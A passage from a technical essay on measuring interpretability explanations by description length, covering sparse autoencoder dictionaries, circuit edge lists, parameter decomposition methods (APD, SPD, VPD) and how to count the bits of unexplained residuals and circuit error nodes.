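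Testing on held-out data, meaning activations that nobody used to build the dictionary, also prevents the same trick. A memorised row rarely matches a new activation, so even the nearest row leaves a large error and the dictionary fails the tolerance. The test works because the dictionary is a code fixed before anyone looks at the new data, so it cannot have been tailored to them. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend using the loss on test data when the dataset is small, and Fel and colleagues measure their residuals on held-out activations.

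A held-out test does not replace counting the dictionary's bits, however. A dictionary with a row for every possible 128-token sequence would pass the test perfectly because it already contains every new activation, and only its number of bits counts against it. The test also fails to rule out superfluous features. A feature that is never active does not worsen the results on new data and adds nothing to the entropies, but stating its direction still takes 5,376 bits. And if passages in the test data also occur in the training data, as often happens with text from the web, some of the memorised rows will still match.

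### Features that can be understood separately

A message can be short and accurate on new data but still useless as an explanation, even when its length includes everything the receiver needs. For example, the sender could transmit the text, at 15.6 bits per token, together with GPT-2 small. The receiver would run the text through the network and obtain every activation exactly. The network has about 124 million weights, which at 32 bits each, spread over 300 million tokens, add 13 bits per token, for a total of 29. No SAE comes close to this total, but the receiver would understand layer 8 no better than before.

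Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such messages by requiring *independent additivity*. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of feature activities, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Someone who understands each feature separately must also understand any combination of them. This requirement exists because people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and 25,000 features form 312 million pairs. The meaning of "+" depends on the kind of explanation. For descriptions in words, it usually means putting them side by side, so that "French" and "question" give "a French question". For activations, it means ordinary vector addition.

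An SAE's decoder meets the requirement because each active feature adds its own direction to the reconstruction, whatever else is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that a powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but nonlinear decoders generally do not meet the requirement, since the meaning of one feature's activity could depend on all the others. Using GPT-2 as the decoder is an extreme case, because a token's effect on layer 8 depends on the tokens before it.

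The requirement also determines how they count bits. The total is the sum of the bits for each feature, so the code gets no shorter when features tend to occur together. If two features are each active on half of all tokens, and always on the same ones, the sum is 2 bits per token, although 1 would be enough. They do allow features to form a tree, in which one feature can be active only when its parent is. This shortens the code because the sender can skip the child whenever the parent is inactive. They also allow groups of directions that are active together, which a person would interpret as one feature with several dimensions.

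Fel and colleagues tested such groups on DINOv3, a vision model. Much of the saving comes from naming a whole group at once. Choosing 16 groups of three directions out of 8,192 groups takes 164 bits, while choosing 48 directions separately from the same 24,576 takes 497. With one of their three designs, groups of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, even with the residual and the dictionary included. They consider the advantage of groups more reliable than the exact best size, because neighbouring sizes had similar totals. Groups are harder to understand, because a person has to interpret up to four numbers together instead of one.

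Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that independent additivity lets a researcher change one feature and understand the effect without considering the rest. This is true of the effect on the reconstructed activations, but not always of the effect on the network's output, because later layers may combine features in other ways. For example, a later layer might respond to "blue" and "square" together but to neither alone. Removing "blue" would then change the output only when "square" is also active. An explanation has to state this dependence as a rule, but a code that transmits only feature activities and a decoder cannot include such a rule.

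## Counting the bits for the rules between features

The simplest code for the second term of the score, L(rules | features), is an edge list. Each edge specifies a feature in one layer, a feature in a later layer, and a weight for how strongly the earlier feature affects the later one.

### The length of an edge list

Take two dictionaries of 25,000 features, one on each side of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small. An MLP layer processes each token's activations separately, using two matrices of 768 × 3,072 weights with a nonlinear function between them. Naming both ends of an edge takes 2 × 14.6 = 29.2 bits, and a weight of 7 bits brings the edge to 36.2. The layer itself has about 4.7 million weights, which take 33 million bits at the same precision. The sender therefore always has the option of transmitting the layer instead of the edges:

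| What the sender transmits | Millions of bits |
|---|---|
| The MLP layer's own weights | 33 |
| An edge list with 10 edges per feature | 9 |
| An edge list with 100 edges per feature | 91 |
| A weight for every possible pair of features | 4,375 |
| One dictionary of 25,000 directions | 134 |

The edge list becomes longer than the layer at about 36 edges per feature. The order of the edges carries no information, and a code that omits it needs only about 17 bits per edge, which raises the limit to about 79 edges per feature. That is still few when feature directions overlap, because almost every earlier feature then has some slight effect on every later one. Dropping the slight effects shortens the list and moves them into the residual.

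Regression is one way to decide which edges to keep. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each later feature's activity as a weighted sum of the earlier features' activities. They minimize the squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. This penalty is a proxy for the number of edges, much as an SAE's L1 penalty is a proxy for L0, but it doesn't measure bits. Two edges with weights of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one edge with a weight of 1, but they take twice as many bits. The penalty also ignores the size of the dictionaries, although naming an edge takes more bits as they grow. Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies and leave the layer's nonlinear behavior in the residual.

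Grouping features can also shorten an edge list. A circuit for a single prompt may contain hundreds of features. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) automatically merge features with similar meanings into "supernodes". Their "compression" makes a circuit easier to read, but they don't count bits. A bit count would have to include the list of which feature belongs to which group (about 1,500 bits for 300 features in 30 groups) and the errors from treating all members of a group alike.

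### What the edge list has to beat

If the target is the layer's weights, an explanation of this size is too long even without any rules. The layer holds as many numbers as 6,144 feature directions, and each dictionary has 25,000. The receiver also couldn't recover the weights from the dictionaries and edges, because the edges only describe effects on features. The sender would have to transmit the difference between the actual weights and what the receiver could reconstruct.

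If the target is the network's outputs on all inputs, an explanation has to be compared with the whole network. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, which take about 870 million bits and reproduce its outputs exactly. Dictionaries for its twelve layers would take 1.6 billion bits. An explanation of one narrow behaviour can be much shorter. For example, a circuit of 300 features and 2,000 edges takes 1.6 million bits for the feature directions and 47,000 for the edges, about a 500th of the network's length. Circuits remain shorter in total only if they cover few behaviours or share features, since 500 such circuits with no shared features would be about as long as the network.

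If the target is the activations, the bits for the rules matter mainly when data are scarce, as do the bits for a dictionary. Suppose the rules determined the later features' activities perfectly. The sender could then leave out those activities, saving about 1,100 bits per token. Over 300 million tokens, a table with a weight for every possible pair of features adds only 15 bits per token, so the score would hardly penalize an explanation in which everything affects everything. Over one million tokens, the same table adds 4,375 bits per token, far more than it saves.

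Under each target, the network's own weights are a strong alternative to a list of features and edges, which is one reason to build the explanation from the weights. Another, given in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms if training encodes them there.

### A description length for mechanisms

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It splits a network's weights into C parameter components that add up to the original weights. A component can span several layers and can be zero in most layers.

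The simplest component sits in one matrix and has rank one, so it consists of one direction in the matrix's input and one in its output. The component adds the output direction in proportion to how far the incoming activations extend along the input direction. It therefore contains two features and the rule that links them. A component of rank r is the sum of r such pieces.

Braun and colleagues derive their score from the bits needed to list the components that a network uses on one input. If every component has rank one, the sender uses log₂ C bits to name each component in use and α bits to state its attribution, a number that measures how much the component matters to the output. Ayonrinde and colleagues used the same code for SAE features.

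Now suppose that the network always uses two rank-one components together. Listing them separately takes 2 log₂ C + 2α bits. If the sender merges them into a single component of rank 2, one name is enough, and the total falls to log₂ C + 2α. Allowing components of any rank gives the description length of an input x:

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank)

The sum is over the components used on x, and a component's rank is the sum of its ranks across all the network's matrices.

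This formula determines when two components should merge. Merging saves log₂ C bits on every input that uses both. On an input that uses only one of them, the sender has to list the whole merged component, which takes α bits more than the half that matters. Merging two rank-one components therefore shortens the average description if

(share of inputs that use both) × log₂ C > (share that use exactly one) × α

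For example, suppose C is 1,024, so a name takes 10 bits, and 3% of inputs use both components while 2% use exactly one. Merging the components saves 0.3 bits per input and adds 0.02α bits. It adds 0.14 bits if α is 7, so the components should be merged, but 0.4 bits if α is 20, so they should stay separate.

Braun and colleagues point out that α = 0 would merge everything into the original network, while a very large α would leave only rank-one components. They treat α as a setting for how finely to divide the network, whereas in the derivation it is the number of bits needed for an attribution. If researchers can set α freely, the same network has a separate shortest description for each value, and the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

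### Experts that explain nothing

Braun and colleagues show by example that a short description of this kind can be completely false. Suppose a network can perform ten tasks. Someone takes ten other networks of the same shape, each an expert at one task, and calls their weights the first ten components. The eleventh component is the original network's weights minus the sum of the ten experts' weights.

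The eleven components add up exactly to the original weights, whatever the experts contain, because the last component is the difference between those weights and the sum of the experts. On each input, the right expert alone produces the right output, so the sender has to name only one component. Yet the experts may work in a completely different way from the original network, and the exact sum would not reveal this.

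Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the output stay the same when any or all of the unused components are removed or weakened by any amount. The experts fail this test. If every component except the third expert is halved on an input for the third task, the resulting weights are the average of the original network's and the third expert's, and the average of two unrelated networks generally computes nothing useful.

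The formula for L(x) would reject experts whose weights have a high rank, but the ablation condition is needed to rule out simple ones. Braun and colleagues call this condition the assumption of parameter linearity, because it requires mechanisms to combine by addition in the weights. They regard whether it holds in networks larger than their toy models as an empirical question.

### From bits to a trainable loss

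Like L0, the number of components in use and their ranks are whole numbers, so APD replaces each with something smoother.

APD finds the components in use by estimating from gradients how much removing each one would change the output. It then runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimates, and training reduces the difference between this output and the original one. The researcher sets the average number of components kept per input in advance, so the method does not minimize it. In two of the three main experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained some intermediate activations to match the original network's, since a network could otherwise reach the same outputs by different steps.

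APD approximates rank with a penalty on singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that make up a matrix. The penalty raises each singular value to a power below 1 and adds up the results. At a power near 0, the sum is close to the number of pieces. At higher powers, shrinking a component lowers the penalty even though its rank stays the same.

A third loss penalizes the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. This difference is the residual when the target is the weights, but APD measures it in squared units instead of bits. The researcher chooses coefficients that set the relative importance of the losses, and one of these coefficients absorbs log₂ C. The resulting loss takes its form from a code length, but its value isn't the length of any message.

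### Three toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

The first model compresses its input features into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds them. One version has 5 features in 2 dimensions and another has 40 in 10. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, so the correct components are the individual columns. APD found them with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 in the smaller version and 0.996 in the larger, where 1 means identical directions. But the components were only 89% and 94% of the correct length. Braun and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage comes from a conflict between the rank penalty and the accuracy of the output. A true count of ranks would not fall when components shrink. Training on the smaller version was also very brittle.

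The second network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. For each input xᵢ it has to return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each function is spread over several neurons, which it shares with other functions. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components, because some usually stop being used during training, and obtained a component for each of the 100 functions. They then tested the ablation condition by removing a random half of the components. The error stayed small as long as they kept the components for the active inputs, and rose sharply when they removed those too. The errors fell into two clusters, though, because some components also computed part of a second function.

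This flaw depends on how many components APD keeps. On average, one input is active at a time. When Braun and colleagues kept 1.28 components per input, APD sometimes spread one function over several components, but more components carried out two functions each when the average was exactly one. The description length was meant to minimize the number of components kept, but that number had become a setting that affected the result.

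The third network performs the same task with its 50 neurons divided between two layers. APD, this time starting with 200 components, again found components for individual functions, and these spanned both layers. An ordinary SAE could not represent them because it describes one layer at a time. More of the components combined two functions than in the single-layer network.

These experiments show that the losses can recover mechanisms in networks built to have them. They are weak evidence about the bit count itself, because Braun and colleagues did not compare L(x) for the correct components with L(x) for wrong ones.

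### Random ablations in place of a bit count

APD needs a lot of memory because it stores every component at the full size of the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with SPD, a method that uses less memory and divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

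SPD also tests the ablation condition during training. For each input, a small learned function assigns every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. The network must still give its original output. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0, so that only the subcomponents the network needs for that input keep a high importance.

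When every subcomponent has rank one, APD's formula reduces to the number of subcomponents in use multiplied by (log₂ C + α), so minimizing that number is the same as minimizing the bits. SPD's penalty is a smooth version of that number, but SPD has no term that decides which subcomponents belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues studied networks simple enough that they could group the subcomponents by eye, and they left a general method for later work.

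On the networks that squeeze features together, SPD almost eliminated the shrinkage:

| Network | Length ratio under APD | Length ratio under SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |

SPD also avoided a form of feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on a network with an inserted matrix that copies its two-dimensional input unchanged. An activation-based method could keep dividing this copy into ever narrower features, but SPD found two rank-one pieces, the fewest that can add up to the matrix. APD failed on this network.

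For the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD and SPD give different decompositions of the second weight matrix, which carries the neurons' results back to the output. APD divided it into about 100 components, one per function. SPD divided it into 50 subcomponents that are all in use at once, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's decomposition is right and that APD's resulted from a poor choice of how many components to keep.

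The bit count, however, favors the 100 smaller components. If each of APD's 100 components had rank one, and the network used one per input, APD's formula would give 6.6 + α bits for this matrix. A single component of rank 50 takes at least 50α bits. At α = 7, the totals are about 14 bits for the smaller components and at least 350 for the single one. The single component is the better choice only because the smaller ones do not reproduce the output well enough under random ablation. When the penalty on importance is too strong, SPD produces roughly one subcomponent per function, and its output errors become large. The choice between one mechanism and a hundred therefore depends on how a researcher weighs brevity against error, and SPD does not measure the two in a common unit.

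### A language model's weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended this line of work to a small but complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. The model needs an average of 205 of them at each token position.

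SPD ablates subcomponents with random masks, which rarely hit on the most damaging combination. In a language model, that combination could make the output worse than random. VPD therefore trains against an optimizer that searches for the most damaging masks. The optimizer can weaken only the subcomponents that count as unimportant.

It also adds a penalty on subcomponents that the model uses often. The penalty on importance is the same for one subcomponent that serves two unrelated purposes, each on 1,000 positions, as for two subcomponents with one purpose each, because both cases total 2,000 uses. The additional penalty multiplies a subcomponent's number of uses, n, by log₂(1 + n). This penalty is 2,000 × 10.97, or about 21,900, for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 1,000 × 9.97, or about 19,900, for the two separate ones, so training favours separate subcomponents.

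The logarithm can be justified by counting bits. If the sender rounds a subcomponent's numbers, the error does damage every time the model uses that subcomponent. To keep the total damage below a limit, the sender has to state frequently used subcomponents more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often each is used. Fel and colleagues used similar reasoning to assign ½ log₂ N bits to each number in a dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues, however, say they settled on the logarithmic form largely by trying alternatives.

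They measured how well the model predicts text when they keep different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the undivided model had reached the same loss:

| What remains in the model | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
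| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents that supposedly perform all the computation at a given position do about as well as a model early in training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an SAE of 16 million features in one layer of GPT-4, which recovered 10% of the training compute, although the two models may not be comparable on this measure.

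The decomposition fails against worst-case masks once the search for them runs long enough. The divergence between the original and altered predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.9. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore severely damages the output, which the ablation condition was meant to rule out.

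Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, every idle circuit adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out across many circuits. A search that removes only the circuits whose noise has a negative sign can leave noise that adds up to a large error, even in a correct decomposition. To make such errors harder to produce, they apply the same masks to all texts in a batch when they evaluate the model. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should cover the ablations someone would realistically perform.

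They also compared VPD with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from a few active features. VPD gave better predictions at the same sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer, or all the numbers in the active units, which is the count closest to bits. The advantage disappeared when they trained and tested both methods on the same objectives, although VPD was more robust when the test differed from the training.

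After training, VPD can group its rank-one subcomponents into larger components in a separate step that uses an explicit description length. Here too, a parameter α sets how readily they merge. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually. The grouping considers only subcomponents in use at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens.

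The decomposition still leaves out some rules. Each subcomponent maps one direction in a matrix's input to one direction in its output, but signals between matrices pass through nonlinear functions, where subcomponents can interact. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to trace the flow of information between subcomponents, but acknowledge that this does not explain the computation. They describe the length of the parameters in use as a proxy for the length of the computation, and know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

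### The bits for stating every component

APD, SPD and VPD all penalize the components used on each input, but none of them counts the bits needed to describe the full set of components once. The receiver needs that description to know what the components' names refer to.

VPD needs many bits for these rules. A rank-one subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they explain. The explanation is about as long as the weights, so any saving has to come from needing only a small part of it at a time.

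Leaving the full set of components out of the count allows another false decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one component for each input, chosen only to produce the right output for that input, plus a final component that is never used and makes the components sum to the right total. This lookup table is like a dictionary that memorises every activation, and counting the bits needed to state its components would penalise it in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues instead rely on the ablation condition to exclude it.

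A calculation for one million token positions illustrates the difference. It uses APD's formula with α at 7 and also 7 bits for each stated number, and generously assumes that the lookup table needs only one rank-one piece per position:

| Bits per position | Components in use | Stating all components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | 129,024 | 198 | 129,222 |
| VPD's subcomponents | 4,158 | up to 268 | up to 4,426 |
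| One component per position | 27 | 26,880 | 26,907 |

If we count only the bits that specify which components are in use, the lookup table is more than 100 times shorter than VPD's decomposition. It is six times longer once the components themselves are also counted. The undivided network takes the fewest bits to state, so a score that counted only those bits would never favour dividing a network.

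The 4,158 bits per position measure how much of the network a person would have to examine to follow one prediction. This is sensible to minimize, but it differs from the length of a code for the network's behaviour. Nobody would need to send a message containing even the combined total, because a receiver with the weights and the text can simply run the network. A code fixed beforehand is guaranteed to compress accidental patterns only rarely, but that guarantee does not automatically apply to this measure.

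## Counting the bits for what is left unexplained

The third term of the score, L(residual | features, rules), is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's errors. Interpretability researchers usually measure these errors in other units, such as squared distance or the share of answers that match. Adding them to the bits for features and rules requires a code that expresses errors in bits.

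### From squared error to bits

Suppose the target is the network's activations. The receiver decodes the features to get x̂, and the sender then transmits the difference x − x̂, one number for each dimension, rounded to steps of size Δ. The usual choice is a Gaussian code, whose codewords are short for differences near zero and grow with the square of the difference. If the average squared difference is v, and Δ is small by comparison with typical errors, each number takes on average

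½ log₂(2πe v / Δ²) bits

where e is about 2.718. Halving v therefore saves half a bit per dimension, whatever the step size.

The raw activations follow the same formula with their own variance, σ². An explanation that reduces the variance from σ² to v saves ½ log₂(σ²/v) bits per dimension. The GPT-2 SAE explains 93% of the variance, so v is 0.07σ² and the saving is 1.92 bits in each of 768 dimensions, or 1,473 bits per token. The list of active features takes 1,405. With steps of σ/32, at which a raw activation takes about 7 bits, the full comparison is:

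| Bits per token | Features | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0 | 5,412 | 5,412 |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 3,939 | 5,344 |

An SAE that explains 93% of the variance shortens the whole message by just over 1%. Most of an activation's bits record fine detail, and the sender must still transmit nearly all of it. With the exact count of feature sets, which comes to about 1,100 bits, the message is 7% shorter.

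The calculation also assumes that all 768 dimensions have the same variance. If the variances differ, the share of variance explained is a poor guide to the number of bits saved. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the total variance, and an explanation removes 99% of the variance in that direction and none elsewhere. It explains 89% of the total variance but saves only ½ log₂ 100, or 3.3 bits per token. The equal-variance formula would give about 1,230 bits per token.

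Raw activations also take fewer bits to send when their variance is unequal across directions. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and the sender can use a separate Gaussian code for each one, with fewer bits where the variance is small. If half of the directions evenly shared 95% of the variance, and the other half evenly shared the rest, this code would save 460 bits per token. Raw activations would then take about 4,950 bits, and the SAE would still take fewer only if the variance of its residual were similarly uneven. Sending the directions adds about 4 million bits, a thirtieth of what the SAE's dictionary takes. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not compare their SAE with principal components, which are a stronger baseline than raw activations. The 68 bits in the table are therefore not evidence that sparse features compress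 activations better than principal component analysis, a much older method.

### When the target is the network's predictions

An error in the activations affects the output only if later layers respond to it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines this in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. It divides an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, then adds each part back to the reconstruction. Adding back either part improved the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so squared error was a fair measure of how much the error harmed predictions in that layer. It would be a bad measure for an error in something like the "French" direction from the earlier example, which no later layer uses.

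If the target is the output, the sender can correct the predictions directly. Suppose the sender transmits tokens drawn from the network's probabilities, P, but the receiver has only the explanation's probabilities, Q. They have to use a code built from Q, so a token takes −log₂ Q bits instead of −log₂ P. The average excess is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

which is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the extra code length per prediction that results from having the explanation instead of the network, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

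Suppose the network gives "Ana" a probability of 0.9 and "Ben" 0.1, while the explanation gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A name takes 0.47 bits on average with the network's code and 0.80 with the explanation's, so the residual is 0.33 bits per prediction. Another explanation gives "Ana" 0.999. If "Ana" is the right answer, this explanation is better at the task than the network. Its residual is still larger, at 0.53 bits, because "Ben" takes 10 bits whenever the network produces it.

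The divergence can also be tiny when the network and the explanation rank different answers first. If the network gives "Ana" a probability of 0.48 and the explanation gives it 0.55, their top answers differ, but the residual is only 0.014 bits. A researcher who wants to explain which answer the network ranks first should count these mismatches separately.

### Adding the error or limiting it

Once the error is measured in bits, a researcher can add it to the bits for features and rules, and so weigh gains in accuracy against the extra features they require. For the GPT-2 SAE, halving the residual variance saves 384 bits per token and each active feature takes 21.6 bits, so halving the variance lowers the total if it requires at most 17 more active features per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues and Gauderis and colleagues instead set a tolerance for the error and minimise only the bits for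 features and rules.

The case for a tolerance is that a trained network lacks the kind of noise found in ordinary data. Statisticians add the two terms because a hypothesis detailed enough to reproduce that noise predicts new data badly, and minimising the sum discourages that much detail. A trained network computes the same activations each time it receives the same input, so everything the explanation misses is a real part of the computation. How much of it to explain therefore depends on the researcher's purpose. Gauderis and colleagues allow the error to be a squared distance or a KL divergence, and the researcher can restrict the measurement to the inputs that matter for that purpose.

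The drawback is that errors within the tolerance add no bits. At a tolerance of 7%, an SAE that leaves 7% of the variance unexplained scores the same on error as one that leaves 1%, although their residuals would differ by 1,078 bits per token under the Gaussian code. Also, the guarantee that a code rarely compresses accidental patterns applies to complete messages, which have to include the corrections.

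Adding the terms still leaves a tolerance to choose, because the step size Δ acts as one. Errors much smaller than Δ round to zero, so reducing them further saves no bits. With steps of σ/32, this happens when the residual variance is well below a thousandth of the original variance.

### Errors that circuits carry along

Methods for finding circuits often keep the error as an extra part of the circuit, without limiting it or counting its bits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the SAEs' errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Their circuits contain feature nodes and error nodes, which together reproduce the activations exactly. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Marks and colleagues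 acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, performance fell severely.

In a similar experiment with Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani compute the error on the original input and hold it constant, so the model with SAEs inserted gives the same outputs as the model without them.

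In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another on a single prompt. They replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and add the missing difference back at each layer as an error term, so the outputs match exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with single-layer transcoders, notes that the match holds only for that input because each input has its own error terms.

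In an attribution graph, these error terms appear as nodes with no inputs, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as nodes that "pop out of nowhere". In one of their example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output began at the prompt's tokens and the rest at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% began at the tokens. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled text, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

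None of these methods minimises a description length, and displaying the errors is better than hiding them. But a score that counted only the features and edges of such a circuit would be useless. Deleting a feature would save 21.6 bits at the GPT-2 SAE's rate, and the error node would absorb whatever the feature had contributed, so the match would stay exact. Features could be deleted until each layer had only an error node containing the entire activation. This "explanation" would have no features, rules or residual, so it would score zero bits, which no real explanation could beat.

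Counting the error nodes prevents this. Under the Gaussian code, the GPT-2 SAE's error takes 3,939 bits per token, the same number as 182 active features take. If only the output matters, the researcher can instead remove the error nodes, run what remains and count the divergence from the original predictions.

Marks and colleagues have some evidence that error nodes do not always contain the mechanism. When they removed only a few features, the model could no longer do subject–verb agreement, even with every error node left in place. The model still needed the error nodes to work normally.

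### Circuits that miss the network's mistakes

An average residual can be small because the inputs the explanation gets wrong are rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Its main example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the same name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues used. GPT-2 scored the wrong name higher than the right one on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

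Zhang and colleagues tested one circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and others found by three automated methods. They replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits agreed with GPT-2 on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. This is surprising because all three automated methods are designed to match GPT-2's output probabilities, not the right answers.

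Near-ties could explain the gap, since a small error can then change the preferred name. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers on which GPT-2's preference was equally weak. The hand-built circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the mistakes. Near-ties mattered more in some other tasks. For one circuit in a Llama model answering science questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% when the comparison used equally weak preferences, below the 54.9% for mistakes. One circuit for completing Python documentation also reproduced mistakes slightly more often than correct answers.

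The rarity of mistakes only partly explains the low agreement on them. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half the total weight in one automated method, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Restoring attention heads that the hand-built circuit had left out was more successful. These heads move information between tokens. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reached 17–41%, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reached 20%.

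Further tests linked many of the recovered mistakes to the object in the sentence. Of the 137 mistakes that only the extended circuit reproduced, 107 changed to the right name when the added heads received information about "snack" instead of the original object. This is strong evidence that the first circuit omitted part of the mechanism, although it comes from one circuit and one task.

The improvement is almost invisible in the overall agreement, which rises from 98.6% to 98.7%. A rule that always gives the right name would do better than either circuit, at 99.1%. A bit count can separate them. Suppose the sender transmits GPT-2's choice on every prompt to a receiver who already has the explanation's choice, using a code based on how often GPT-2 agrees with each answer:

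| Explanation | Mistakes reproduced, of 225 | Disagreements on correct answers, of 25,775 | Bits for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the right name | 0 | 0 | 1,865 |
| Hand-built circuit | 32 | 170 | 1,768 |
| Extended circuit | 169 | 276 | 1,002 |

The extension saves 766 bits. Naming 63 additions out of the 3,574 that Zhang and colleagues considered takes about 450 bits, so the extended circuit gives a shorter total description. This assumes that the receiver already has GPT-2's attention heads, since the weights of a single head would take about 1.4 million bits.

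The result is different with a tolerance of 1% disagreement, because both circuits fail and the rule that always gives the right name passes, although it explains none of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on mistakes separately from agreement on correct answers, and a researcher who prefers a tolerance could set one for each. They consider reproducing mistakes a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

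### Why the residual should include interventions

An explanation could reproduce every answer the network gives, right or wrong, and still describe the wrong mechanism. The two accounts of neurons P and Q in the XOR network, for example, make different predictions only when someone changes P or Q. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about features by strength, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. For the strongest claims, they require intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes.

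A description length can include this evidence if the message covers interventions as well as ordinary inputs. The sender and receiver agree on a list of changes to make inside the network. The explanation predicts the effect of each change, and the sender transmits corrections to those predictions. Gauderis and colleagues let researchers measure the error on interventional data.

Interventions can also measure mismatches that error terms hide. Ameisen and colleagues' corrected model has no residual on the original prompt because they added the errors back. They then changed features in both this model and the real one, holding the error terms constant. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the real effect. Under the equal-variance Gaussian code, a prediction this accurate saves only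 0.66 bits per dimension over no prediction. The mismatch grew much larger over later layers. The graphs were still informative at a coarser level, since the influence they assigned to one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

The size of the residual depends on which interventions are on the list. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations outside the hand-built circuit with activations from other prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of GPT-2's mistakes, up from 15.2%, but agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Extreme changes can also push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, as with the worst-case masks that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their language model. The researcher therefore has to settle the list before seeing the explanation. Otherwise, they could choose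 interventions that it predicts well.

Even a well-chosen list of interventions cannot exclude every false explanation. If the alignment map is unrestricted, a false explanation can fit every interchange intervention with no residual, so only the bits needed to state the map can count against it.

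## Whether the total charges for the joint choice

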